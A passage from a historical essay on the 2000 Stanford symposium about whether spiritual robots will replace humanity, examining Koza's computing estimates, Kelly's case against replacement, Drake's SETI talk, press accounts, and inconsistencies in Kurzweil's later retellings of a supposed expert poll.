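| Pentium II, 1,000 processors | 2000–2002 | 3 × 10^16 | 48 minutes |

One of the cluster's 350-MHz processors would have needed 33 days on its own. Linksvayer's "months" is a little high for a PC of that speed, but about right for the older PCs many people still had.

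The figure of 10^15 also agrees with the group's records. *Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000 that Performs a Half Peta-Flop* (Bennett, Koza and colleagues, 1999) lists 23 runs behind the 14 human-competitive results. The runs used an average of 1.5 × 10^15 cycles, with a median of about 0.8 × 10^15. They ranged from 9 × 10^12 cycles for a small sorting network to 1.1 × 10^16 for a circuit that supplies a steady voltage. The list covers only runs that produced a result, so failed attempts would add to the total computation.

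But these runs were used to design filters and amplifiers, classify proteins and control a robot, not to model seconds of thought. The average run scored 33 million candidates, using about 47 million cycles on each, and Koza notes that the simulators took most of the computer time for most such problems. The computer time a run needs therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to simulate a circuit, which has no obvious connection with how hard it is to think. A faster simulator would have shortened the "brain second" without any advance in the study of intelligence.

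Koza may have meant something simpler, the amount of computing a brain does in a second. His figure of 10^15 lies between Moravec's estimate of 10^14 and Kurzweil's of 2 × 10^16. On this reading, the 1,000-processor cluster was nearly 3,000 times slower than a brain. If speeds doubled every 18 months, a cluster of that size would catch up after eleven or twelve doublings, or about 17 years, so the gap would not be much of a barrier by 2100.

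Linksvayer's reading gives a larger obstacle, but exponential growth could overcome it too. If a program had to learn twenty years of mental activity, one second at a time, and each second took 10^15 operations, the total would be 6 × 10^23 operations. The cluster of 2000 would need about 57,000 years to perform them. After 24 years of doubling every 18 months, a similar cluster could do the work in roughly one year. The example is invented, and real learning does not come in separate seconds, but it shows that 10^15 is too small to justify Koza's pessimism by itself.

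The assumption that the pieces add up is much more doubtful. Robert Bradbury's (2000) *RE: Hofstadter Symposium*, a message to the mailing list where Linksvayer had posted, quotes another member, Billy Brown, as saying that people might evolve small components but that "putting it all together is a big problem". Bradbury agreed. He thought the interesting difficulty was whatever weighs the results of the separate parts and chooses between them, and he observed that car crashes show that even people choose wrongly. If each new part has to work with all the others, adding the last one may take far more than 10^15 operations. Koza's runs each solved a single problem, so they can't be used to estimate how many.

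### Kurzweil's replies on software

Kurzweil told the audience that Moore's law, or something like it, also applied to software. Linksvayer thought this was the one gem in the talk, because it contradicts most people's intuition, and was eager to hear the reasons. When Holland asked for them during the discussion, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

Better tools help programmers, but not nearly as much as the claim requires. If programmers' productivity had grown at the pace of Moore's law, a programmer in 2000 would have finished in one day what took almost three years in 1980. That may be possible for a few routine jobs, such as drawing a window on a screen, where someone else has already written most of the code, but it is not believable for software in general. Tools also don't help much with Holland's main complaint, since a programmer who has no idea how understanding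 works will not learn it from better tools. Kurzweil's fuller answer to this complaint was his plan to copy the brain's methods.

Later in 2000, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier took Holland's side in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*. He saw no evidence that computers were improving fast enough under Moore's law to overcome the problems of software without new intellectual achievements. He suspected that the trouble might lie in the nature of complex systems, because evolution is slow too. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. In every example he knew, the parts of a system that can change fast cannot change very much. Lanier presented this as a metaphor, and it is limited because a computer can run through generations much faster than owls can breed.

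Koza's experience doesn't fully support either side. Between 1987 and 2002 the computing power behind his group's longest runs grew about 130,000-fold, and the results went from toy problems to old patented inventions, then recent ones, and finally new inventions. Koza concluded that genetic programming could turn faster hardware into better results. That weakens Holland's case, because much of the gain came without a new theory of intelligence. But it doesn't support Kurzweil's claim about software, since Koza credits the growth in computing power. Much of that growth came from using more processors rather than faster chips. The group's cluster was 13,900 times as powerful as its LISP machine, mainly because it had 1,000 processors instead of one.

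Each step up in Koza's list also took roughly ten times as much computing as the one before. If that pattern continued, and computing power doubled every 18 months, his group could expect one step every five years. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce steady rather than explosive progress. The steps are Koza's own categories, though, and nobody knows how many more it would take to get from a patentable circuit to a mind.

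Kurzweil's other reply was better. Using his speech-recognition software as an example, he pointed out that a program has to learn something only once, and then anyone can copy it. A run of 10^15 operations shared among a million users works out to a billion operations each, or about one second on a 1,000-MIPS desktop. People can't copy what others have learned, so every child has to learn to read from the beginning. Linksvayer was persuaded that the amount of computation needed for learning was therefore mostly irrelevant. Bradbury made the same point about brains, which are expensive because of their training, since their materials cost only a few dollars.

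Copying removes any worry that intelligent machines would be too expensive to use widely, but not the worry that nobody will succeed in making the first one, because there is nothing to copy until one run has worked. It does help indirectly with making the first one, since researchers can build on each other's finished programs instead of evolving everything again. As Holland had said, they still need to know which abilities to train and how to score them.

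In March 2016, long before 2093, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1. According to *Future Shock*, a post on the Inflection Point blog written during the match, people had generally thought such a program was ten years away. AlphaGo learned which moves were worth examining from human games and from playing against itself, so it did not need Holland's 62 doublings, and the rules of Go supplied the clear score that he had said was often missing. Software has also improved faster than he expected. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months since 2012. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, quoted by Banzhaf in *Evolutionary Machine Learning*, concluded in 2019 from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing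 power eventually work best, by a large margin. These methods have succeeded without the theory of intelligence that Holland thought they would need.

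## Kelly's answer of "no way", and Drake on extraterrestrial intelligence

Kelly expected machines to become very capable and, unlike Holland and Koza, raised no objection about software. He doubted only that machines would replace people. He expected an enormous variety of machine minds, each good at something different, to exist alongside humanity. The transcript of his talk contains his whole argument. Drake, who spoke next, discussed the search for minds on other planets. The notice that Tripathi circulated lists Drake's talk among the recordings TechNetCast had not yet released in June 2000, but the written evidence of what he said comes from two listeners' short accounts.

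### The title, one word at a time

Kelly got a laugh by saying that, perhaps unlike everyone else, he would try to answer the question. He went through six words of the title in reverse order.

To put 2100 in perspective, he counted in human generations of 25 years. The earliest cities were about 10,000 years old, so civilisation had lasted 400 generations. People had thought about robots for roughly eight of those and had built electronic computers for two. The date in the symposium's title was four generations away. Becoming civilised had been one great shift, and the question was whether generation 404 would go through another. He offered the count to give a sense of scale rather than to answer that question.

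Kelly predicted a "100-year identity crisis" over "humanity". Newspapers, novels and films would keep asking what humans are and what they are good for, because people were making so many things that did what only people used to do. Kelly began to ask "who will we be" and corrected himself to "who will be we". He was evidently quoting Hofstadter, which supports the recollection of listeners who remembered that phrase from the opening remarks.

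On "replace", Kelly said that one species very rarely replaces another, and that the same is true of technologies. He called robots "mind children", a phrase borrowed from Moravec. Parents train children for the day they let them go, he said, and never letting go would be cruel. Joy feared machines that copied themselves beyond anyone's control, but Kelly thought a technology's power was proportional to its "out-of-controlness", so he took Joy's worry as a sign of how powerful these machines would be. He thought people should train the machines to be good citizens and accept that at times they would be beyond human control.

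Kelly said the most "spiritual" event he could imagine was contact with an extraterrestrial mind, and that building an artificial mind would amount to the same thing. On the word "will" in the symposium's title, he asked what technology "wants", apparently meaning the direction it tends to take whatever individual inventors intend. He admitted that nobody had a good theory of this. He guessed that technology tends to get smaller, get faster and do whatever humans do, and he called the last of these "Kelly's Law". He then answered the symposium's question with "no way", and the audience applauded.

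### Whether newcomers drive out the old

Kelly argued from biology that new species mostly fit in among the old ones, since Earth has two million species now and did not have them four billion years ago. He said species had died out because of comets or "internal troubles", not because other species displaced them.

The count is weaker evidence than he thought. Palaeontologists estimate that more than 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct. If two million are alive today, at least 200 million have existed, and newer species could have replaced 198 million of them one for one without changing today's total. Comets can't explain most of the extinctions. The palaeontologist David Raup estimated that the five great mass extinctions account for only about 4 per cent of them, and an impact is the accepted cause of just one of the five.

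His view of competition was better supported. New Zealand now has about as many introduced plant species growing wild as native ones, yet only a handful of the natives have died out. Moravec had argued the opposite, using the example of South American marsupials that supposedly lost to more efficient northern mammals. That example has become weaker, since the largest marsupial-like predators seem to have disappeared before the northern cats arrived.

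But newcomers can destroy a species without competing for its way of life. An international scientific assessment in 2023 found that invasive species had played a part in 60 per cent of recorded extinctions, often by eating native species. The dodo, for example, died out within a century of sailors reaching Mauritius with their rats and pigs. The arrival of humans, an unusually intelligent species, has been especially bad for other species. Even if no robot wanted a human's place in the world, robots could still put the land and energy that people need to other uses.

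### A calculator and a million specialists

Kelly took a calculator out of his pocket and said it was better at arithmetic than every mind in the room. Nobody felt threatened by it, because it was so unlike a person. He then sketched in the air a chart of minds, with whales and people in different places, the guppy and the hamster perhaps lower down, and the calculator far away in a corner. The guppy was probably a reference to Moravec, who had compared his robots' computers to one earlier that afternoon. Linksvayer remembered a graph with many small dots, each a niche for some intelligent entity.

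Moravec had ranked lizard, mouse, monkey and human on a single scale of computing power. Kelly's chart instead gives a mind a separate score for each ability, so one mind is better than another overall only if it is at least as good at everything. If a machine had a 99 per cent chance of beating people at each of 100 independent abilities, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of beating them at all 100 (0.99^100). These numbers are invented, but they show why a machine could be far ahead in most respects and still not be a substitute for a person.

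The protection disappears when there are many machines. If one is best at arithmetic, another at driving and a third at nursing, there may be a machine that does each task better than people do, even if no single machine does them all. "Kelly's Law" predicts this outcome. Kelly told the audience that technology would aim at everything people do, "not as a single species, but as a million different species", and that people would have many competitors.

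Something similar happened to horses. No single machine does everything a horse did, but tractors, lorries and cars together took over the work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses are in no danger of extinction, so Kelly would be right that nothing had replaced them as a species, but most people would want a better future than that for themselves.

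Kelly thought people would do "anything we want to do" once machines did all the other work, and he called this a great liberation. People might own the robots, whereas horses did not own the tractors that replaced them. But Kelly did not say who would own the robots or how everyone else would pay for food and housing. Moravec had suggested taxing the robots, although he was much less attached to humanity's survival.

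His comparison with children is also awkward for his answer, because children do replace their parents. Each of the 400 generations he counted replaced the one before it, and people accept this because they regard the next generation as their own. Anyone who saw robots the same way might find replacement tolerable, as Moravec did, but Kelly's "no way" denied that it would happen.

### The written version

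Kelly later put a written version of the talk on his website, The Technium. The date in its image's filename suggests that he posted it in March 2006, but much of the text seems older. It mentions a "prosperous long boom", refers to people "in this room", and gives the World Wide Web's age as less than 2,000 days, which was already too low in 2000. The text may be based on his notes for Stanford, so where it differs from the transcript, he had not necessarily changed his mind.

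Kelly drops the words "no way" and instead calls replacement unlikely, saying people are far more likely to redefine themselves than to disappear. He also limits his claim about biology to most extinctions and adds climate change to the causes. His remark about generations is now mistaken. He writes that if people turned into robots in 2100, civilised humans would have had the shortest lifespan of any species, but civilised humans are not a species. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or 12,000 generations by his measure.

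The largest difference concerns what robots will do. Kelly still includes "Kelly's Law", but a few lines later he asks whether robots will be able, or even want, to do everything humans do, and answers no. He says people will make robots mostly for jobs that people dislike. This helps with the problem of the million specialists, since some work would remain human by choice. But it is hard to reconcile with the law and with his view that powerful technologies escape their makers' control.

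Kelly also gives robots a reason to keep people around. He writes that humans find great value in other creatures and other minds, and he sees no reason why robots would not value humans as much. People do value whales, but they first hunted several species almost to extinction. Kelly seems to have seen that robots might not value humans automatically, because in this version he says that training them to be good citizens involves instilling values, so that they make responsible decisions after people let them go.

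### His later case against superhuman AI

Kelly kept developing the idea of many kinds of mind. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), he wrote that human intelligence is a collection of intelligences and only a small part of what is possible. He made the full argument in *The AI Cargo Cult* (*Wired*, April 2017), which is also on his website as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.

There he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Machines can outrun and outlift people, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of thinking, because engineers always face trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

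*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to this kind of argument, contends that the trade-offs constraining human minds do not limit artificial ones. To see how this could be true, suppose a person divides 100 units of brainpower equally among ten skills, and a machine divides 1,000. The person has 10 units for each skill and the machine has 100. A specialist machine that put all 1,000 units into one skill would beat the generalist machine at it, as Kelly says, but the generalist would still beat the person at all ten. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog, also calls Kelly's argument unconvincing and says it is almost certain that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence.

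Kelly also predicted that none of the new minds would be general purpose. That now looks wrong, because a single language model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

In another part of the essay, Kelly comes close to the view that Hofstadter had left off the panel. In theory any computer can carry out any computation, but only with unlimited time and memory. In the real world speed matters, so Kelly concluded that very human-like thought would need very human-like tissue, though he did not think intelligence in general would. If he is right, uploading would produce a poor or very slow copy of a person. Kurzweil could reply that a fast enough computer makes up for an unsuitable design, and that his estimates of the brain's computing power were meant to show how fast it must be.

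Kelly also asked Kurzweil for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that it rises in levels, each requiring exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms, so exponential effort produces steady progress. Koza's results had followed much the same pattern. Kurzweil still thought few levels remained and was comfortable with his date of 2029 for human-level machines. Kelly took the reply as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, but steady progress can also take machines past human level well before 2100.

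He ended more cautiously than in 2000. He admitted he could be wrong, put the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero", and agreed that engineers should work out how to give machines values that match people's.

### Drake and the search for other minds

Drake spoke about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence rather than about building intelligent machines. The fullest account is by The Integrity Papers' listener, who understood him to say that the technology was within a factor of a thousand of monitoring the whole sky over a broad range of frequencies. New antenna arrays were making searches more sensitive, and researchers were considering signals other than the usual kinds. A radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so a tenfold improvement in sensitivity lets astronomers detect the same transmitter about three times as far away and search a volume of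 space about thirty times as large.

He also showed a cartoon of himself at a blackboard with an alien, who was correcting the Drake equation. He had drawn up the equation for a conference he organised in 1961, and Science News' *The Drake Equation Turns 50* dates its first appearance, also on a blackboard, to 1 November of that year. As Centauri Dreams' *Reconsidering SETI and the Drake Equation* (2006) explains, it estimates *N*, the number of civilisations in the galaxy with which people might communicate:

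*N* = *R*\* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*c × *L*

The factors are the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation remains detectable. In the cartoon, the alien deletes a factor of 0.2, which multiplies Drake's estimate of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by five.

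Linksvayer was unimpressed, and remembered little except a joke about judging aliens' intelligence by the size of their radio telescopes. The joke is close to actual practice, since the search defines intelligence as the ability to build a radio transmitter, according to Caltech's magazine, *Engineering & Science*. Astronomers can detect nothing else at such distances, so they use a single test, which a whale would fail. Kelly had just argued against this kind of test.

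Neither witness records a clear answer from Drake to the question in the symposium's title, and his known views don't imply one. A Stanford News Service notice for a lecture he gave at the university in 1998 describes the long-held view that intelligent life on Earth arose from common processes, which should have operated in many planetary systems. That view concerns how often intelligence evolves, not whether it goes on to build its own successors.

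The question affects *L*, the last factor in Drake's equation, although no account has him mentioning this at Stanford. If technologies like those Joy warned about usually destroyed their inventors, *L* would be short and there would be few signals to detect. If robots replaced their makers and kept transmitting, *L* could be very long, and an astronomer on Earth might be unable to tell from a signal whether the robots or their makers had sent it.

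## How the meeting was reported in 2000 and how Kurzweil has described it since

In the note that Engelbart forwarded, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute told members to expect "heavy press attendance" at the symposium. General web searches turn up no newspaper report, though newspaper archives may hold one. Wired News, an online service by then owned separately from *Wired* magazine, published a report within three days, and a reader copied a short passage into an email. Most other accounts come from people who attended out of personal interest and wrote for readers who shared it.

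Three days after the symposium, an Australian current affairs programme interviewed Joy by satellite, along with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Damien Broderick (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, found Joy articulate, impassive and nothing like a mad scientist, although Joy once repeated a prepared line where it no longer quite fitted. Broderick, who had written a book about the singularity, admitted some irritation that the same people had declined to interview him about these ideas three years earlier.

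### Who wrote the accounts

A week before the symposium, the technology site Slashdot posted a notice from Chris Callison-Burch of Stanford, who later offered a tape of the event to anyone willing to put it online. The notice was therefore publicity rather than reporting. Slashdot's editor called the speakers an all-star cast but wondered whether the more basic question was whether computers could be conscious at all. The editor wrote that Aibo, Sony's robot dog, "is not Fido". Hofstadter had chosen his panel to avoid the debate over whether computers could be conscious.

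The largest group of witnesses wrote to the Extropians mailing list, whose members mostly welcomed the technologies under discussion. The list had close ties to Merkle, one of the speakers. Jones called him "our own", and some subscribers also belonged to the Foresight Institute, which described him in nearly the same words. Finney, who had not attended, accused Joy of "fearmongering" and of exploiting the public's worries about genetically modified food.

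These writers also assumed their readers knew the arguments. Ken Clements, whose message More quotes, thought most of the concepts would not seem advanced to the list but were "quite a lot for a public meeting". Linksvayer called Moravec's thoughts on consciousness run-of-the-mill daydreaming for Extropians, though pleasant to hear in public. This may be why the messages mostly describe how the speakers came across and include little of their reasoning. More planned a web page where the panellists could answer one another and members who had attended could add comments. He intended to wait for the webcast before writing his own comments.

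The long report in The Integrity Papers, on the Ceptual Institute's website, is unsigned. Its author wrote it on 5 April for several mailing lists about complexity, the study of systems with many interacting parts. The author was disappointed that only one person in the audience had mentioned complexity all day, and thought Koza was the most unappreciated thinker in the room.

The author was also promoting the institute's website. After the talks, the author gave Hofstadter a card and asked him to contribute to the site, which supposedly contained some of what Hofstadter was looking for. Hofstadter replied that he never got involved with anything to do with the internet.

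This is the most vivid report, but it mixes what people said with the author's interpretations. The author attributes to Holland the view that it was too early to discuss spirituality in machines, then adds that he "didn't say those words, but his demeanor did." Incidents such as Kurzweil's mock press release are unlikely to be invented, especially since the author admits to laughing at it, but opinions that only this report attributes to a speaker are much less certain. To their credit, the author ends by inviting every panellist and audience member to post a different account beside the report.

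Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* gives the warmest praise, calling the symposium the best debate on machine intelligence "seen in academia in years". The institute had an obvious interest in the meeting because one of its own people spoke there. Apart from the praise and a link to the recordings, the item mostly repeats the organisers' announcement and adds nothing about what happened.

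### The recordings

The day before the symposium, Steven told the Extropians that he was trying to get his company to webcast it, because he was in England and too far away to attend. Callison-Burch would provide the tape if someone else could arrange the digitising and hosting. It is unclear whether Steven's efforts had any effect, but by 2 April More understood that *Dr. Dobb's* TechNetCast would have the recordings soon.

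On 27 May, eight weeks after the symposium, Steven reported that Hofstadter's introduction was finally online, but that TechNetCast had postponed the second part until 30 June. He suspected that TechNetCast saw too little public interest, and suggested that list members post messages demanding the rest.

Either Steven's date of 30 June is wrong or TechNetCast changed its plans, because the notice that Tripathi circulated on 21 June lists the talks by Kurzweil, Joy, Moravec, Holland and Kelly as already available. Steven probably meant 30 May, which was a Tuesday. The four further release dates in Tripathi's notice (20, 22, 27 and 29 June) are all Tuesdays or Thursdays, while 30 June was a Friday. Those four dates match the number of parts that remained (the talks by Drake, Merkle and Koza, then the panel discussion), so the discussion was presumably due on 29 June. The Stanford Channel, TechNetCast's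 partner, also sold videotapes.

### Joy's joke about operating systems

Broderick copied to the list a Wired News passage about a joke from the panel discussion. The speakers were discussing how Moore's law applies to operating systems, the basic software that runs a computer. "The size seems to be Moores Law. Its function is fixed," Joy said, and the crowd howled. The reporter offered this as an example of what "passed for comic relief" at such a serious meeting. Broderick could not see why anyone had laughed, and asked whether he or the reporter had missed something.

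Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), a list member who wrote about artificial intelligence, explained it as a joke about Microsoft Windows. Every eighteen months, Windows would need twice as much processing, memory and disk space to do the same things, or about a hundred times as much after ten years. Microsoft was a plausible target because Joy's company competed with it and had been suing it since 1997 over the programming language Java.

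Davis, who was in the audience, answered Broderick the next day. In Davis's account, Hofstadter noticed Joy's low spirits and passed him a question about whether software was good enough for machine intelligence, "since he knows operating systems". Joy looked up, almost smiled, and described the future of such software as "a bigger pile of the same crap". Jones, whom Broderick quotes, remembered Joy saying it with a "perfectly straight face".

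The Wired News wording is more likely to be what Joy said. The reporter put it in quotation marks and published it within days, and it is clumsy in the way speech often is. Davis wrote later, after reading the Wired News version, and warned that the words were a paraphrase. Joy may also have said both things. The two accounts do not really conflict over who prompted him, because the copied passage names nobody. Davis is the only witness to Hofstadter's part, and describes Joy's mood as confidently as his words, although nobody in the audience could have known why Joy looked unhappy.

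Kurzweil had claimed that something like Moore's law applied to software, and Holland had asked him why. In both versions, Joy answers that software grows exponentially in size but not in what it does. He had helped write an important version of the Unix operating system, so the sceptics had an expert on their side on this point. His answer fits awkwardly with his essay, in which he feared intelligent robots by 2030 largely because the hardware would be ready. If faster computers only make room for bulkier software, that danger is further away, though this doesn't affect the danger from engineered germs.

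### Verdicts on Joy and Merkle

Jones thought Joy had done an admirable job but Merkle a far better one. Linksvayer called Joy "wrong" and annoying, and Merkle "right" and extremely annoying (the quotation marks are his). Linksvayer had formed the same impression of Merkle at an earlier event with the physicist Michio Kaku, and concluded that Merkle was a brilliant researcher and a "rotten public spokesperson". The Integrity Papers' listener saw Joy as a humanist and "a most sensible scientist", and Merkle as an industrialist who seemed to have come to find recruits.

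The most useful of these judgements go against the writer's own side. Jones rejected Joy's conclusion but praised his performance, and Linksvayer shared Merkle's conclusion but found him almost unbearable. Their remarks are fairly good evidence that Joy spoke well and that Merkle irritated even people who agreed with him. The Integrity Papers' listener liked the speaker with the more congenial argument and disliked his opponent, which may reflect how the two men spoke or only the listener's agreement.

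### Kurzweil's story of a Stanford conference

Kurzweil has told several audiences that Stanford held a conference because of his prediction, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. The earliest known version is in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, a transcript of a panel discussion apparently held in November 2016, since the speakers refer to Donald Trump and to the previous day's events. "Stanford held a conference on this startling claim and we took a poll," Kurzweil said. He said the experts' consensus was that human-level machine intelligence would take hundreds of years, if it happened at all, and that 25 per cent thought it never would.

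Kurzweil gave the same figures in 2017 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, and said that "the Stanford AI department" had found his prediction daunting. *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics* (Thompson, 2017) is an edited version of that conversation for *Wired*, so it is not a separate account.

The numbers had changed by the time Kurzweil recorded *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. It seems to date from 2022, since he said that 2029 was six or seven years away. He described an international conference in 1999 at which AI experts from around the world were polled for the first time. In *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, a BBC Science Focus interview from about 2024, he said that 1,000 people attended. In a speech in Barcelona in March 2025, included in the transcript collection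 *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he put the conference in 2000 and said that several hundred AI experts came.

| Date of telling | Source | The conference | Experts' estimate | Share who said never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Worth | At Stanford, after the 1999 book | Hundreds of years | 25% |
| 2017 | Council on Foreign Relations | Held by Stanford's "AI department" | Hundreds of years | 25% |
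| About 2022 | Lex Fridman Podcast | International, in 1999 | 100 years | 20% |
| About 2024 | BBC Science Focus | 1,000 people | 100 years | Not given |
| March 2025 | *Ray Kurzweil* | Several hundred experts, in 2000 | 100 years | About 20%, by implication |

The Barcelona version sounds more favourable to Kurzweil than the others because he said that about 80 per cent of the experts agreed with him that human-level machines would come. In the podcast, the same 80 per cent did not expect to live to see them. He had begun to count these experts as agreeing with him about the outcome instead of disagreeing with him about the date.

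The significant change in Kurzweil's account came between 2017 and 2022, when "hundreds of years" became one hundred and the share of outright sceptics fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Transcription errors probably do not explain this, because the hundred years appear in three separate sources and the 80 per cent in two. Software produced the Barcelona transcript, however, and garbled some of its numbers. At one point, computers appear to get slower per dollar between 1939 and the present while improving 75 quadrillion-fold.

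In the podcast version, Kurzweil calls the hundred years an average, but a set of answers in which a fifth are "never" has no average. He may have meant the median (the middle answer) or an average of only those who gave a date, but it is impossible to tell without the original question and results. The poll also would not have been the first of its kind, unless "worldwide" is taken strictly, because the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists a similar question in 1972.

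### Whether he means the April 2000 symposium

Kurzweil does not name Hofstadter or the conference in any of these versions, so linking his story to the symposium is an inference. The place fits, and so does the year in the Barcelona speech. Hofstadter called the meeting largely because of Kurzweil's book, and the announcement described its scenarios as "often shocking", which is close to Kurzweil's memory that people found his date alarming. Stanford's computer science department was one of the sponsors. The Integrity Papers gives a crowd of 700 to 800, which is between "several hundred" and 1,000.

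Other details of Kurzweil's account do not fit. A professor from Indiana organised the symposium, and the question on the programme was about 2100. The announcement does not mention 2029 or a poll. It invited the general public, so most of the several hundred people present were presumably not AI experts. The eight speakers included an astronomer and a journalist. Kurzweil also said in Barcelona that he was the only person at the symposium who expected human-level machines by 2029. He may have been the only one to name that year, but Joy gave 2030 as the date for a possible intelligent robot.

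No known account of the symposium mentions a poll on when machines would match people. The accounts are very incomplete, which weakens this as evidence that no poll took place. Linksvayer wrote that the discussion was "mostly a blur" and listed only three things he remembered. Merkle had asked for a show of hands on another subject, so somebody could have asked for one on this. Still, a vote by the whole audience on the central question of the day would have been easy to remember, and Linksvayer was interested enough in the speakers' predictions that he regretted not asking them about human extinction.

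Kurzweil's figures may instead be a memory of the panel. Two of the eight speakers, Holland and Koza, were sceptical, which would make 25 per cent. But Holland believed that machine intelligence would come eventually, so he would not have answered "never". The estimate of a hundred years could come from the symposium's title, since 2100 was a century away. Both explanations are guesses, and the title does not account for the "hundreds of years" in the older versions.

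Kurzweil may also have combined several meetings. Witnesses to the symposium made similar mistakes. Jones, for example, compared the crowd with the one at an early nanotechnology conference in Palo Alto, which he called "nanocon" and tentatively dated to 1990. Six months later, Miller pointed out that the only Nanocon had taken place in Seattle in February 1989, and that the Palo Alto meeting was Foresight's first, held that October. Jones made these errors after about ten years, while Kurzweil was looking back 16 years in the earliest known version of his story and 25 in the latest.

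No other known meeting fits Kurzweil's accounts better overall. Hofstadter's Stanford symposia of 1997 came before the book. His smaller symposium of 1999, which Wikipedia mentions, matches the year given in the podcast but took place in Indiana. The event that Scientific American covered later in 2000 included Kurzweil, Joy and Moravec, but Carnegie Mellon hosted it. The Singularity Summit of May 2006 was at Stanford and drew more than a thousand people, which might explain the attendance in the BBC interview. But Kurzweil helped start that event and would hardly describe it as Stanford's reaction to a book from seven years earlier. A smaller academic workshop with a proper poll may have taken place in 1999 or 2000 and left no online record.

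One passage from 2017 is slight evidence that Kurzweil was not describing the April 2000 symposium. A few minutes after telling the Council on Foreign Relations about the Stanford conference, he brought up Joy's essay, said it was a response to his book, and recalled the "firestorm" it caused. (*Wired*'s edited transcript omits this mention of the essay, which was the magazine's cover story.) Kurzweil did not mention that Joy had been at the conference, although Joy was one of the main speakers in April 2000. He may have had no reason to connect the essay with the conference. The recording of the symposium's panel discussion would show whether anyone took a vote that afternoon, but it could not rule out that Kurzweil meant a different conference.

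### What the story is used to prove

Kurzweil tells the story to show that experts have gradually moved towards his date. When he told it in 2017, he also cited two later conferences. He said the consensus was 50 years at Dartmouth College in 2006 (about 2056) and 20 to 30 years at Asilomar, California, in 2017 (between 2037 and 2047). By his figures, expert opinion moved towards his date even if the Stanford poll is left out.

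Kurzweil's memory of the Dartmouth poll can be checked against a record of it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom report that 41 per cent of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent answered "never". Kurzweil's "consensus" of 50 years therefore made the experts sound considerably more optimistic than they were. The error weakens his argument, because a more sceptical starting point would make the later change of opinion larger. It also suggests that his figures for an undocumented poll six or seven years earlier are only rough.

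Kurzweil also overstated how much experts now agree with him. In the podcast he said that AI experts "now basically agree with me", relying on forecasts from what the transcript calls "Meticulous", evidently Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join. A 2022 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of about 2060 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter standard than the Turing test he was discussing. When the same surveyors repeated the question in 2023, the median was 2047.

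## What Hofstadter said about these predictions after the meeting

Hofstadter was one of the experts who moved towards Kurzweil's date, though late and unhappily. For years after the symposium, he thought machines with human minds were probably centuries away. In 2023, he said he feared they might eclipse people within five or twenty years. He had disliked the prospect all along, mainly because of what it seemed to imply about people.

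### An essay for Holland and a second meeting at Stanford

Hofstadter wrote about the predictions in "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", an essay in Booker, Forrest and colleagues' (2005) *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, the volume honouring Holland. The essay is probably several years older than the book, since Koza's chapter dates from 1999 and another contributor, Herbert Simon, died in February 2001. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, a 2006 blog post, places the essay shortly after Kurzweil's 1999 book, so Hofstadter may have written it within months of the symposium. The blogger describes it only as a discussion of Hofstadter's philosophical reservations. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, a former student of Hofstadter's, listed it among the few academic treatments of the subject. Chalmers also mentioned the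 1999 Indiana symposium, which slightly strengthens the evidence for that meeting.

On 13 May 2006 Hofstadter returned to Stanford for the Singularity Summit and spoke immediately after Kurzweil. In the announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil had repeated that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029 and added that civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. Hofstadter called his talk "Trying to Muse Rationally About the Singularity Scenario".

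Psybertron Asks' *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blogger's summary of the talk, lists Hofstadter's doubts about the short timescales, immortality, time travel and "hockey-sticks" (curves that run almost flat and then shoot upwards). The blogger guessed that the talk was from 2007 or 2009, but only the 2006 summit took place at Stanford.

Another viewer recalled Hofstadter saying that an exponential curve has no "knee", or point where it suddenly bends. He was right. If computing power doubles every 18 months, its graph over any 15 years has the same shape as its graph over the next 15, but with numbers on the vertical axis a thousand times larger. The viewer objected that the knee is where the slope reaches 1, but that point depends on the units. Counting speed in thousands of MIPS instead of MIPS moves it 15 years later. Hofstadter's argument is a good answer to the claim that people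 are living at the bend in the curve, but it hardly affects Kurzweil's date for human-level hardware, which he got by comparing computers with an estimate of the brain's computing power.

According to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *A Different Take on Futurism* (2010), a guest post on a blog sympathetic to Kurzweil, Hofstadter also argued that technology might follow an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. The simplest such curve is

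*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

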